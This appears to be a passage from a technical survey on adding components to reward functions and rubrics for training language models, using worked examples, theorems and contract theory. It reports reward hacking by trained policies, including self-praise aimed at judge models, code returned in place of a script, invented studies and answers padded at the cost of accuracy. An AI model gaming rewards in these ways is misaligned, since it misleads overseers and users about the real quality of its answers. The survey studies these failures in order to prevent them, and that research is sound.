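In finance, the win rate rose from 37.2% with the initial rubric to 49.6% after refinement with four varied pairs. In medicine, one good pair made the rubric more accurate but slightly lowered the HealthBench score, and the most accurate rubric did not produce the best policy. These differences are small and could be due to chance. GPT-4.1 both wrote the rubrics and judged the win rates, so the smaller gain on HealthBench is the more independent evidence. In longer training runs, the refined rubrics delayed overoptimization but did not prevent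 it.

### Criteria written against an exploit

Designers can also wait for the policy to exploit the rubric and then prohibit what it did. Huang, Zhuang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Rubric Anchors*, examined responses with abnormally high rewards from early training runs and classified the tricks they found. One was self-praise, in which the policy states how relevant its own advice is and the judge model rewards the claim. They wrote a defence rubric against these tricks and applied it in all later stages of training. They credit it with preventing sudden jumps in reward and allowing longer training. Their final model scored 5.2 points higher on average than the starting model, but this gain reflects the whole training programme, which used more than 10,000 rubrics. They also found that adding rubrics indiscriminately brought only marginal gains.

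*CARE* (Li, Song and colleagues, 2026) automates the repair of rubrics during training. At each training step, it compares the policy's highest-scoring response to a prompt with a reference answer that GPT-4.1 wrote with the rubric in view. If a judge model finds that the response meets a criterion only superficially, the judge rewrites the criterion or adds a ban, and any response that breaks a ban gets no reward. If the judge finds no exploit, it turns the largest difference in quality between the two answers into a new or sharper criterion. In one case, a user wanted a sports broadcast script but the rubric required only a script, so the policy returned Python code. The judge added a criterion requiring a broadcast script.

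Li and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Base for 300 steps and tracked its win rate against the anchors. With a fixed rubric, the win rate peaked around step 100 and then declined. Adding two general criteria against exploits delayed the decline to about step 220. With the full procedure, the win rate was still rising at step 300, and three repeat runs each ended at 45%. But each prompt came up only about three times in training, and a revised rubric takes effect only when its prompt next comes up, so the experiment tested about two rounds of revision per prompt. On InfoBench, an external test of instruction following, the model trained with the full procedure scored 83.9, compared with 81.2 for the one trained with the fixed rubric.

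In the same experiments, the criteria added by Li and colleagues' version of OnlineRubrics improved Arena-Hard results but lowered the InfoBench score from 81.2 to 79.0 for the base model and from 83.3 to 80.4 for the instruction-tuned one. Researchers may not get the best performance from a rival method, but the result suggests that the benefits of OnlineRubrics depend on the prompts and the benchmark.

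A wrong diagnosis can do more harm than leaving the rubric unchanged. When Li and colleagues used only the repair step, the InfoBench score was 82.9. When they also removed the anchor, so that the judge had to recognize exploits without help, the score fell to 77.4, well below that of the fixed rubric, although Arena-Hard still improved. In an audit, two stronger judge models both agreed with 95.2% of the diagnoses made with an anchor but only 65.3% of those made without one. Many of the bans made without an anchor probably punished legitimate answers.

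### Faults that nobody sees or names

All these methods need a person or a model to detect a fault. The robot arm's software checks for a missing feature only if someone pushes the arm. OnlineRubrics requires every new criterion to be based on a difference between two responses, so a factual error that appears in both produces no criterion. In Li and colleagues' procedure, a weakness that the policy shares with the reference answer is just as hard to detect. Lang and colleagues' analysis suggests that faults the judges cannot observe are even harder to detect.

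Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, tested what happens when a rubric omits important faults. They trained policies on medical and science prompts and checked the results with three leading models from different companies. With a weak judge in training, many of the gains were false. Of the criteria that the judge marked as newly met, the share that all three reference models marked as unmet rose during training from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With a strong judge, the shares stayed between 15% and 28%, with no upward trend.

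The strong judge did not make up for what the rubric left out. Judges who used the rubric preferred the trained policy, while judges who compared the answers without it preferred the original model. The trained policy's answers had become more complete but less factually correct, concise and relevant. The rubrics in this experiment gave every criterion a positive weight, and most of the gains came from criteria that reward an answer for including something. HealthBench scores kept rising under the strong judge. A benchmark made of rubrics may omit the same faults, so Zhang and colleagues' results also call for caution.

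Comparing judgements made with and without the rubric is similar to the robot's confidence test. It can show that something is missing before anyone knows what, but someone still has to find the missing criterion. The comparison also only works if the judges without a rubric notice the fault themselves.

Adding a criterion for one fault may leave similar faults unpenalized. Li and colleagues catalogued more than twenty kinds of exploit, many of them similar. A response can gain credit through repetition, irrelevant material or features that nobody requested, so a ban on repetition still leaves the other two. New criteria can also create new exploits. For a question about music and plant growth, the procedure replaced a criterion requiring specific studies with one requiring at least two named studies or experiments. A policy could meet the new criterion by inventing two studies, unless the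 judge checks that they exist. Mahmoud and colleagues found that about a third of the false credits went to answers that met only one part of a multi-part criterion, so making a criterion more detailed can make it easier to get credit without fully meeting it.

Some recent methods try to keep these repairs under control. *AMARIS* (2026) records lessons from earlier revisions, such as that a criterion for wit led to sarcasm, and instructs the model that revises the rubric to keep it as small as possible. *RubricArmor* (2026) tests the rubric adversarially to find defects before training. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) leaves out a random subset of the criteria at each training step, so that a trick aimed at one criterion earns a reward less often. This works without anyone identifying the trick, but it cannot supply a criterion missing from the rubric.

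## When a small addition raises the true objective

A criterion can describe a real fault and still make the trained policy worse, depending on which responses the policy already gives. For a component added with a small weight, a short calculation gives the exact condition.

### The covariance condition

Let R(x, y) be the true value of a response, and let J(π) be the average of R over a policy's responses. Suppose training on the current reward has reached its penalized optimum q, and the designers add a component f with weight λ. The new optimum, q_λ, gives each response a probability proportional to q exp(λf/β).

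As λ grows, the logarithm of a response's probability changes at the rate (f − average f)/β. Probability moves toward responses that score above the policy's current average on f and away from those that score below it. Multiplying each change in probability by R and adding up the results gives

dJ/dλ = Cov(R, f)/β

The covariance is the average of R times f minus the product of their averages. It is positive when responses with high f tend to have high true value R. *Murphys Laws of AI Alignment* (2025) uses the same derivative, with the covariance taken under the policy at that λ. At λ = 0 this is the policy already trained on the earlier components, so the addition helps at first exactly when f and R have positive covariance among responses from that policy.

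The covariance is computed within each prompt and then averaged over prompts. A component that gives high scores on easy questions, where every answer is good, can correlate strongly with true value across a dataset and still have zero covariance within every prompt.

For a yes-or-no component, its covariance with true value on a prompt equals p(1 − p) times the difference in average true value between responses that meet the criterion and responses that don't. Here p is the share of responses that meet it. The factor p(1 − p) is 0.25 when half the responses meet the criterion and about 0.01 when one in a hundred does, so a small penalty for a fault the policy rarely shows has almost no effect.

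Small weights also move the policy very little, because the divergence between q_λ and q is roughly λ²Var(f)/(2β²). Halving a small weight therefore halves the gain but cuts the divergence to a quarter. If the covariance is negative, halving the weight halves the harm, but only changing the weight's sign produces a gain.

A falling training loss does not show whether the true objective is rising or falling. *Reward-Aligned Reweighting for On-Policy Distillation* (2026) proves a similar result for small training steps in distillation, where a student model learns to match a teacher's probabilities for the next token. The student's loss falls at a rate equal to the variance of the training signal, while its expected reward changes at a rate equal to the covariance of signal and reward. The loss therefore falls whenever the signal varies, even if the covariance is negative and the expected reward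 falls too.

### A point for length, before and after training

Suppose a prompt has four possible responses, all equally likely under the reference policy, and β is 1. The existing proxy r₁ gives three points to a response that addresses the question. The candidate f gives one point to any response over 100 words. Responses A and B don't address the question; A is short, while B is long and contains some useful background. C is a short, direct answer, and D is the same answer with padding.

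| Response | r₁ | f | True value | Probability under the reference policy | After training on r₁ | After training on r₁ + f |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 | 0 | 25% | 2.4% | 1.3% |
| B | 0 | 1 | 2 | 25% | 2.4% | 3.5% |
| C | 3 | 0 | 4 | 25% | 47.6% | 25.6% |
| D | 3 | 1 | 3 | 25% | 47.6% | 69.6% |
| Average true value | | | | 2.25 | 3.38 | 3.18 |

Under the reference policy, long responses have an average true value of 2.5 and short ones 2, so the covariance is 0.25 × 0.5 = +0.125. Training on the length bonus f alone raises the average true value from 2.25 to about 2.37, so a team that tested only this bonus would conclude that it works.

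After training on r₁, the policy almost always addresses the question. Long responses now average 2.95 in true value and short ones 3.81, so the covariance between length and true value is about −0.21. Adding f at full weight lowers the average true value from about 3.38 to 3.18. Length adds two points of true value to a response that misses the question but subtracts one from a response that answers it. The covariance therefore becomes negative once more than two thirds of the policy's responses address the question, a threshold the policy reaches when r₁ gives those responses a bonus of only 0.69 points.

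Designers get the same final policy whichever of the two components they add first. *How to post-train on a surrogate* (2026) proves that the penalized optimum is unique, and that optimum depends only on the components' sum. The order does affect how much credit each component receives. If f comes first, its marginal effect is +0.12 and that of r₁ is +0.82. If r₁ comes first, its effect is +1.13 and that of f is −0.20. A component's value always depends on what the reward already contains, so after adding new components, designers may need to retest one that once helped.

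Tests on the reference policy's responses don't reveal the problem here. If ties count as errors, r₁ ranks four of the six pairs correctly, while r₁ + f ranks five. The correlation with true value also rises, from 0.845 to 0.855. Both measures count the comparison between A and B as much as any other, although the trained policy rarely produces either response. Tests on fresh responses from the current policy would reveal the problem, if someone can judge their true value.

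### Parts of the true value that nobody scores

Designers rarely observe the whole of R. If R is a weighted sum of parts u₁, u₂ and so on, the covariance splits in the same way:

Cov(R, f) = a₁Cov(u₁, f) + a₂Cov(u₂, f) + ...

Suppose R is the plain sum of completeness, brevity and accuracy, and f counts specific details. Under the current policy, f might have a covariance of +0.4 with completeness, −0.2 with brevity and −0.3 with accuracy, because some of the details are invented. Its covariance with R is then −0.1. Judges who have no time to check facts would assess only completeness and brevity, where the covariances add up to +0.2, and would recommend adding f. More judgements of the same kind would only make them more certain of the wrong sign. Mahmoud and colleagues' policies similarly became more complete but less correct and less concise.

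Each part can be tracked separately. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) apply the covariance to sycophancy, which they define as agreeing with a user's false belief. Under weak optimization, sycophancy rises if responses that agree with the false belief have a higher average reward than responses that correct it. Such gaps were common in their experiments, and behaviour drifted in every configuration. To stop the drift, they derive an additional component, a penalty on agreement just large enough to keep the policy from becoming more sycophantic than it was before training. Among policies that meet this condition, the resulting one diverges least from the policy that the uncorrected reward would produce.

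*Murphys Laws of AI Alignment* describes a related repair, which removes the part of a component that correlates with an unwanted behaviour. If H marks that behaviour, the designers replace f with f − bH, where b = Cov(H, f)/Var(H). The new component has zero covariance with H, so at first it doesn't push the policy toward the behaviour. Both repairs require someone to recognize and measure the behaviour, which the judges in the example could not do for accuracy.

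### From a small weight to a full one

The derivative describes only the first small step. For a weight of any size, Shapira and colleagues' formula gives the change on a prompt exactly:

J(q_λ) − J(q) = Cov(R, exp(λf/β)) / (average of exp(λf/β))

with both the covariance and the average taken under q. If f is 0 or 1, the exponential also takes only two values, and its covariance with R has the same sign as that of f itself. On a single prompt, a yes-or-no criterion that helps at a small weight therefore helps at every weight. Across many prompts the sign can still change, because a larger weight alters the balance between prompts where the criterion helps and prompts where it harms.

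Graded components are riskier, because the exponential boosts the highest-scoring responses the most. Suppose half of a policy's responses are plain, with an f of 0 and a true value of 0, and 49% contain useful detail, with an f of 1 and a true value of 1. The other 1% are stuffed with invented detail, with an f of 4 and a true value of −2. The covariance between f and true value is +0.16. At β = 1, a weight of 0.3 raises the average true value from 0.47 to 0.50, but a weight of 1 lowers it to 0.10, because the stuffed responses then make up 23% of responses. Shapira and colleagues similarly warn that rare responses with extreme rewards can reverse the direction of a change as optimization gets stronger.

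The most accurate component does not always bring the largest gain either. *Steered Not Stirred* (2026) studies combinations of surrogate rewards and finds that, under weak optimization, the combination that best predicts the true reward also gives the policy closest to the one the true reward would produce. But doubling all of that combination's scores doubles the initial gain in true reward, even though it makes the scores worse predictions.

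Training may also fail to reach the optimum that these formulas describe. For example, a prompt may contain two instructions, with a true value of 1 if the response follows both and 0 otherwise. Giving half a point for each instruction followed can never have a negative covariance with true value, because every fully correct response also gets full partial credit. Yet when Shang and colleagues used this partial credit to train the small model Qwen3-1.7B with GRPO, the model sometimes learned only the easier instruction if the starting policy followed it far more often than the other. In those cases, rewarding only full success taught it both. When the two instructions were about equally hard at the start, both rewards usually worked. There were also exceptions where partial credit taught both instructions quickly and the all-or-nothing reward failed.

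### Additions that leave the best policy unchanged

Some additions are designed to be neutral. They come from tasks in which a policy moves through many states and can collect a reward after each action. If rewards are too rare, learning is slow, so designers add smaller rewards for progress, which is called reward shaping.

Careless reward shaping changes the task. Lecture slides by Klassen (2016), *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, describe a 1998 experiment in which Randløv and Alstrøm rewarded a simulated cyclist for riding toward a goal but did not punish it for riding away. The cyclist rode in circles around its starting point. In Klassen's simplified version, every move loses one point, reaching the goal earns 100, and a move in the right direction earns three extra. A step forward and a step back together earn 2 − 1 = 1 point, so repeating them forever earns more than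 reaching the goal.

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found the form that avoids this. The designer gives every state s a potential Φ(s), such as an estimate of how near it is to the goal, and adds to each move from s to s′ the reward

F(s, a, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where a is the action and γ, between 0 and 1, is the factor by which the task discounts each later reward. With γ = 1 and a potential that rises by three with each step forward, the cyclist also loses three points for each step back. The loop now costs two points, as it did before shaping.

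The best policy stays the same because the additions cancel along any route. Their discounted total is

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + ...

Each potential after the first is added once and subtracted once, so only −Φ(s₀) remains, as long as the final potential is zero or discounting makes it negligible. The policy doesn't choose its starting state, so every policy's total reward shifts by the same amount and the ranking of policies stays the same. In terms of the covariance condition, the component has the same total on every route, so its covariance with true value is zero. Ng and colleagues also proved that any other form of addition, apart from rescaling the reward, can change the best policy in some environment, so a designer would need to know more about the environment to rule this out.

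For a language model, each token (a word or piece of a word) is a step, and Φ could be a score for the unfinished text. With γ = 1, shaping is neutral only if all finished responses to a prompt have the same potential. Otherwise, the shaping rewards sum to an ordinary component that favours some responses over others.

The shaping reward can still change learning. Many methods estimate the future reward from taking each action in each state, called a Q-value. Wiewiora (2003), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, proved that a learner that receives the shaping reward makes the same updates as one that does not but starts with Φ(s) added to its Q-values. The potential therefore works as a first guess about which states are good. The ideal guess is the true future reward from each state, which leaves little to learn. But if the initial values are too low, the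 time needed to find the goal for the first time may grow exponentially with the number of states and actions.

In practice, the gain may be modest. On a simulated humanoid robot, *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards* found that potential-based shaping led to only slightly faster learning than ordinary shaping, though it was much less sensitive to the scale of the added rewards. A potential-based component can have a positive or negative marginal effect without changing the optimal policy, because the marginal effect compares policies after equal amounts of training.

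### What a correlation under the reference policy guarantees

Most components are not neutral, and designers usually choose them because they correlate with good results in familiar behaviour. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) defines a reasonable proxy as one whose correlation ρ with the true reward is positive under a base policy, such as the reference policy. It defines reward hacking as the case where a policy optimized for such a proxy gets less true reward than the base policy. The simulated cars that block a motorway entrance are an example, because average speed correlates with short commutes as long as the cars drive like humans.

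Laidlaw and colleagues prove a lower bound on the true objective. Let P(π) be the average proxy reward, and let σ_P and σ_R be the standard deviations of the proxy and the true reward under the reference policy π₀. Then

(J(π) − J(π₀))/σ_R ≥ (1/ρ) · [(P(π) − P(π₀))/σ_P − √((1 − ρ²) · χ²(π ‖ π₀))]

Here χ² is the average of π/π₀ − 1 over the new policy's responses. In tasks with many steps, it compares how often the two policies reach each state and take each action. If the right-hand side is positive, the new policy must beat the reference policy. With a higher correlation, the policy can move further before the penalty cancels the gain in proxy reward.

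Experiments support penalizing this divergence. In the traffic simulation, the true reward, in thousands, was −2.28 for the base policy, −57.38 after training on average speed without a penalty, and −1.15 with the χ² penalty. In a language model experiment that used a larger reward model as the true reward, the base policy scored 16.37 and the unpenalized policy 9.16. The usual KL penalty gave 16.81 and the χ² penalty 16.94, a difference within the variation between runs. The penalized results are for the best penalty strength in each case, chosen by the true reward. Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026) point out in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* that this choice is impossible when the true reward is unknown.

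The guarantee does not cover responses that the reference policy never gives, since they cannot affect any correlation under that policy. For very rare responses, it becomes too weak to use. If training raises a response's probability from one in a million to one in a hundred, χ² grows by about 100. With a correlation of 0.85, the proxy reward must then rise by more than five standard deviations before the bound guarantees any improvement. Laidlaw and colleagues also construct cases in which some policy beats the base policy on both the proxy and the true reward, yet no policy makes the bound positive.

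For a team adding components, the more serious limit is that the bound compares each trained policy with the reference policy, not with the policy trained before the addition. In the four-response example, the bound guarantees an average true value of at least 2.99 after training on r₁ and at least 3.00 after adding the length bonus. Both policies beat the reference policy, as the bound guarantees, but adding the bonus lowers the true average from 3.38 to 3.18 even though the guaranteed minimum rises slightly.

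Liu and colleagues derive a sharper bound by calculating the lowest true reward consistent with a given correlation. In the example, the bound is 3.38 without the length bonus and 3.18 with it, almost exactly the true averages, so it would have shown the loss. The bound is usually less precise, and a drop in a lower bound does not by itself prove that the true objective has fallen. The calculation also requires designers to estimate the correlation with true value, and Liu and colleagues say there is no principled way yet to choose it.

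Designers can better approximate a new component's marginal effect by treating the current policy as the base policy and the component as the proxy. On a given prompt, Laidlaw and colleagues' correlation then has the same sign as the covariance condition. For the length bonus, the correlation is +0.17 under the reference policy and −0.57 under the policy trained on r₁.

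## What happens to valued attributes that the reward still omits

A component can meet the covariance condition and still leave the reward incomplete, because designers can rarely score everything they value. Strong optimization may then sacrifice what they left out. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, worked out when such an omission makes optimization harmful overall and what could prevent the harm.

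### A budget shared by everything of value

In their model, a person cares about L attributes of the world and always prefers more of each. The person's utility, U, is the true objective. A robot acts for the person, but its proxy reward depends on only J of the attributes. J is smaller than L because nobody can list everything that matters. A constraint C(s) ≤ 0 limits which states s of the world are possible. C increases with every attribute, so once the robot reaches the limit, it can raise one attribute only by lowering another. Each attribute also has a minimum value.

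Theorem 1 states that if the optimization settles on a final state, every attribute missing from the proxy ends at its minimum. If a missing attribute were still above its minimum, the robot could score higher by lowering it slightly and using the freed resources to raise an attribute in the proxy, so the state would not be final. Ending at the minimum isn't necessarily bad, because that level may be tolerable and the gains in other attributes may outweigh the loss.

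Theorem 2 gives the conditions under which the outcome must be bad. For every utility level u, the possible states worth at least u must form a closed and bounded set. Loosely, moving far enough in any direction must lead to a state that is either impossible or undesirable. Then, for any u, however low, optimization eventually pushes utility below u if the floor of at least one missing attribute is low enough. The boundedness condition is also necessary. Without it, some incomplete proxy allows the robot to maximize its score while utility keeps returning to an acceptable level.

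A small example shows why the lower limit on an omitted attribute matters. Let U = a + b, where b can be at most 10 − a², so each extra unit of a reduces the maximum b by more than the last. A robot that maximizes only a starts from a = 0 and b = 10. Utility rises from 10 to 10.25 as a reaches 0.5, then falls. If b cannot fall below 0, the robot stops at about a = 3.2, where utility is also about 3.2. If b can fall to −90, the robot continues to a = 10, where utility is −80.

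Diminishing returns of this kind are what usually satisfy the boundedness condition. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell define an attribute's sensitivity as the utility gained per unit of the shared budget spent on it:

sensitivity of attribute i = (∂U/∂sᵢ) / (∂C/∂sᵢ)

The condition holds if U and C are both sums of separate terms for each attribute, each attribute's sensitivity never rises and approaches zero as the attribute grows, and every attribute uses at least some fixed amount of the budget per unit.

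The theorem applies whenever the proxy includes fewer attributes (J) than the human values (L), regardless of which attributes the designers choose or how the robot optimizes. Under its conditions, a proxy that includes L − 1 attributes has no better guarantee than a proxy that includes one, because even a single missing attribute can fall far enough to cancel all the gains.

### Naming one, two, three and four attributes

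Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate the model with a system that recommends content. Its designers value advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. Utility is the sum of these four attributes, and the sum of their squares cannot exceed 100, a limit that represents users' finite attention. When the proxy contains any two of the attributes, utility rises for a while and then falls.

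If every floor is zero and the proxy is the sum of the n named attributes, the best final state divides the budget equally among them. Each named attribute is then 10/√n, and the utility is 10√n. Suppose the system starts at (2, 3, 6, 6), with little revenue but plenty of diversity and well-being. This state has a utility of 17 and uses 85 of the 100 units available.

| Attributes named | Final state | Utility | Change from the previous reward | Change from the start |
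|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (10, 0, 0, 0) | 10.0 | | −7.0 |
| 2 | (7.1, 7.1, 0, 0) | 14.1 | +4.1 | −2.9 |
| 3 | (5.8, 5.8, 5.8, 0) | 17.3 | +3.2 | +0.3 |
| 4 | (5, 5, 5, 5) | 20.0 | +2.7 | +3.0 |

Each added attribute improves the result, so a team that compared each reward only with the previous one would see steady progress. However, optimizing leaves the state worse than it was at the start unless the reward includes at least three of the four attributes. From a better starting point, even three would be too few. If all four attributes began at 4.5, the state would be worth 18, and optimizing three of them would reduce that to 17.3.

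Because the floors are zero, this example satisfies Theorem 1 but lacks the low floor that Theorem 2 requires. No proxy can bring utility below 10, so the damage is limited.

Utility can also be higher partway through optimization than at the end. With the first two attributes in the reward, the system might use up the spare budget before taking anything from diversity or well-being, which would raise utility from 17 to 19.5. If it then drew equally on diversity and well-being, utility would peak at 20, when all four attributes equal 5, before falling to 14.1. Stopping at that peak would make the incomplete proxy do as much good as the complete one.

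### Remedies and what they require

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's simplest remedy is to make the robot hold every missing attribute constant. If the proxy values the named attributes exactly as U does in the starting state, each gain in proxy reward is an equal gain in utility. In the example, a robot that improved the first two attributes without changing the others would stop at 19.5. But the robot must avoid affecting many attributes that nobody has listed for it, which Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell acknowledge is difficult to implement.

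Their other remedy is to let the person revise the proxy. At regular intervals, the person looks at the state of the world and either switches the robot off, leaves the proxy alone or supplies a new one. Revision alone guarantees nothing, because in the worst case the robot destroys a huge amount of an attribute the proxy omits for a tiny gain in one it includes. The person's safest choice is therefore to switch the robot off immediately.

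The guarantee therefore requires an efficient robot, one that reduces a missing attribute only when doing so increases a named one. The person names the J attributes they care about most in the current state, which are those with the highest sensitivities. Any small, efficient improvement in the proxy then improves utility, because the robot moves resources from less valuable uses to more valuable ones. When the ranking of sensitivities changes, the person changes the proxy. Improvement is assured until the J + 1 highest sensitivities are equal, which may happen before utility reaches its maximum. The robot must also change the world slowly enough for the person to revise the proxy in time, and it must not interfere with their ability to do so.

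Combining the two remedies does reach the maximum. The person names the most and least sensitive attributes, and the robot trades one against the other while holding everything else fixed. In the example, sensitivity is highest for the smallest attribute, so the person starts by naming the first and third. The robot sets both to about 5.2, which raises utility from 17 to 19.5. Naming the second and fourth next brings it to 19.97, and further rounds approach 20. The proofs for these remedies also assume that U and C are smooth, that U has no increasing returns and that the set of possible states has no indentations.

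These revisions resemble adding a missing feature once someone notices it, except that the proxy need not grow, because it can also drop an attribute that no longer needs attention. The model limits how many attributes a proxy can contain at once, but it assumes that the person can see the whole state and judge which attributes matter most. Someone who cannot observe an attribute, such as the accuracy of an obscure claim, would not know when to add it to the proxy.

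### A correct component that does harm

In the four-attribute example, each addition improves on the previous reward. This does not always happen, even when the new component measures something valuable and has exactly the right weight.

Suppose a chatbot's designers value a friendly tone (a), anecdotes (b) and explanation (c), with utility U = a + b + 3c. Tone takes up no space and can reach 10. Anecdotes and explanation share ten sentences, so b + c can be at most 10. The chatbot starts at (0, 0, 10), with ten sentences of explanation in a neutral tone, so U = 30. It is efficient in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's sense and changes unscored attributes only when doing so raises its score.

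Rewarding tone brings the chatbot to (10, 0, 10) and utility to 40. The designers then add anecdotes at their true weight of 1. The reward still omits explanation, so the chatbot replaces all of it with anecdotes and reaches (10, 10, 0). Its score doubles from 10 to 20, while utility falls from 40 to 20. When the designers add explanation at its true weight of 3, utility returns to 40. The three additions change utility by +10, −20 and +20, respectively.

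Giving anecdotes a smaller weight would not have helped, because at any positive weight they still earn more reward than explanation, which is unscored. Checking the covariance condition would have revealed the problem in advance, because among answers that use all ten sentences, each extra anecdote adds one point of value but removes three.

The two examples differ in whether all attributes draw on the same budget. In the recommendation system, the robot can shift resources from any attribute the reward omits to any it includes, so rewarding revenue alone reduces every other attribute to its floor. Adding one of those attributes to the reward can only raise it from there. In the chatbot, cutting explanation doesn't improve tone, so explanation remains when only tone is rewarded and can be lost once anecdotes are rewarded too.

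The table gives the chatbot's final utility under three assumptions about what it does to unscored attributes.

| Components in the reward | Reduces them to zero | Reduces them only when its score gains | Never changes them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tone | 10 | 40 | 40 |
| Tone and anecdotes | 20 | 20 | 40 |
| Tone, anecdotes and explanation | 40 | 40 | 40 |

The middle column shows the example above. In the left-hand column, a correctly weighted addition cannot do harm. The chatbot reaches the best state in which the unscored attributes are zero, and scoring one more attribute only gives it more states to choose from. Additions look most reliable there because the earlier rewards had already reduced the unscored attributes to zero, which left nothing for a new component to displace. A language model usually starts with many useful habits that nobody scores, and the KL penalty helps to preserve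 them. It is therefore probably closer to the middle column, where a new component can displace something that the previous reward left intact.

### Proxies that never rank a worse policy higher

Designers might hope for a reward that omits some attributes but never misleads. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) makes this idea precise by calling a proxy hackable if one policy can score higher than another on the proxy but lower on the true reward. Increasing an unhackable proxy reward therefore never lowers the true reward, whatever path the optimization takes.

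One example is a robot that can clean any combination of an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. If each clean room is worth 1, a proxy that counts only the attic is hackable, because it ranks a clean attic, worth 1, above a clean bedroom and kitchen, worth 2 together. Adding the bedroom makes the proxy unhackable. To score higher, the robot must then clean more of the two counted rooms, which adds at least 1 to the true value, while neglecting the kitchen loses at most 1.

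With different values, adding an attribute can make a proxy hackable. Suppose a clean attic is worth 1, a clean bedroom 1.5 and a clean kitchen 3. A proxy that scores only the kitchen is unhackable, because a clean kitchen is worth more than the other two rooms together. Adding the attic at its correct value of 1 makes the proxy hackable, because it now scores a clean attic above a clean bedroom. A less complete reward can therefore be more reliable if the attribute it scores outweighs everything it omits.

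In these examples, a policy either always cleans a room or never does. Skalse and colleagues prove that if policies can choose actions with any probabilities, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards is the same for every policy. The proxy that counts the attic and bedroom in the example with equal rooms is therefore hackable. A policy that cleans only the attic, 60% of the time, earns 0.6 on both the proxy and the true reward. The proxy ranks it above a policy that cleans the bedroom half the time and the kitchen always, which earns 0.5 on the proxy but 1.5 on the true reward.

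The result still holds when restricted to only policies that score close to the maximum, or only policies that are nearly deterministic. But for any finite set of policies that behave differently, there is an unhackable proxy that is neither constant nor equivalent to the true reward.

Language models sample their responses, so an incomplete reward that ranks policies even slightly differently from the true objective is hackable. Adding components cannot change this until the ranking is exactly right, so hackability is of little help in deciding which component to add. Skalse and colleagues stress that their definition is strict and that a hackable reward may never lead to hacking in practice. A pair of policies counts against a proxy even if training would never produce either of them. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem predicts actual losses, but only under particular assumptions about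 the budget and the floors.

### Adding a performance measure to a contract

Economists have studied a similar question about employees, namely whether a contract that already pays for one measure of performance should also use another. Holmstrom (1979), in *Moral hazard and observability*, considered an employer who sees the result of a job, x, but not the worker's effort, a. The worker dislikes both effort and risk. Pay that depends on x encourages effort but also exposes the worker to bad luck.

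Holmstrom proved that an additional signal, y, can make both sides better off if and only if it provides information about effort that x does not. The signal is worthless when the joint probability of x and y has the form

f(x, y; a) = g(x, y) · h(x; a)

Effort affects only the second factor, which does not contain y, so anyone who knows x learns nothing more about effort from y. In Holmstrom's example, a repairman's pay depends on how long a machine runs before it breaks down. If the employer can find out whether the failed part was under the repairman's control, the employer can pay him more when it was not, which gives him the same incentive with less risk.

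Under the informativeness principle, even a very noisy signal is valuable if it costs nothing to obtain and use. The original proof considers only small changes in effort, but *The informativeness principle without the first-order approach* (2018) provides a condition that also covers large ones.

In his Nobel lecture, *Pay For Performance and Beyond* (2016), Holmstrom recounts moving from models focused narrowly on pay for performance to models of employees with several tasks. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, use the example of teachers whose pay depends on test scores. The tests measure basic skills but not curiosity or creative thinking. A bonus for test scores may make teachers work harder, but it also changes how they divide their attention between the two.

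If the teacher does some of both kinds of teaching, the best bonus per point for basic skills is

α₁ = (B₁ − B₂C₁₂/C₂₂) / (1 + rσ²(C₁₁ − C₁₂²/C₂₂))

B₁ and B₂ are the values of slightly more effort on basic skills and on thinking, respectively. C₁₁, C₁₂ and C₂₂ describe how quickly effort becomes harder for the teacher, and C₁₂/C₂₂ is how much effort on thinking the teacher gives up for each extra unit of effort on basic skills. The bonus is smaller when the teacher is more averse to risk (r) or the test is noisier (σ²), because both increase the denominator.

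With a perfectly accurate test, the denominator is 1. If basic skills are worth 1, thinking is worth 3, and each extra hour on basic skills takes half an hour from thinking, the best bonus is 1 − 3 × 0.5 = −0.5. Paying for the measured skill therefore does harm, even though the skill is valuable and the test is perfect. A negative bonus would encourage teachers to make their pupils fail, and if they can do this without effort, the best bonus is zero. If the two kinds of teaching support each other, C₁₂ is negative and the best bonus is larger than the skill's own value.

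Holmstrom and Milgrom also prove that a fixed wage can be best for a building contractor when one part of the job, such as attention to detail, is vital but can't be measured. The result assumes that the contractor will do some work without a bonus and will divide that work among tasks as the client asks. A bonus for finishing on time would end this cooperation. Similarly, the chatbot explains things without being rewarded for it, but stops once anecdotes are rewarded.

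The two economic models are consistent with each other. In both, an employer who knows the best contract can always ignore a new measure, so having it available cannot do harm. In Holmstrom's 1979 model, effort is a single quantity, so better evidence about it cannot draw effort away from another task. The employer can also redesign the whole pay formula around the new signal. Holmstrom notes that an informative signal may fail to help if the contract must take a restricted form, such as a linear one.

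When there are several tasks, whether an informative measure helps depends on the weights. Suppose a teacher puts effort t₁ into basic skills and t₂ into thinking, at a cost of (t₁² + t₂²)/2, and the school gains t₁ + 3t₂. One accurate test measures t₁ + t₂. The school does best by paying 2 per point, which leads the teacher to choose t₁ = t₂ = 2. The gain is 8 and the cost is 4, so the net gain is 4.

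Suppose the school adds a second accurate test that measures t₁ alone. If it pays 1 per point on that test, because basic skills are worth 1, the teacher chooses t₁ = 3 and t₂ = 2. The gain rises to 9, but the cost rises to 6.5, so the net gain is only 2.5. The school does best if it deducts 2 per point on the new test and raises the rate on the first test to 3. As long as the teacher cannot deliberately lower the scores, the teacher then chooses t₁ = 1 and t₂ = 3, and the net gain is 5, the highest possible.

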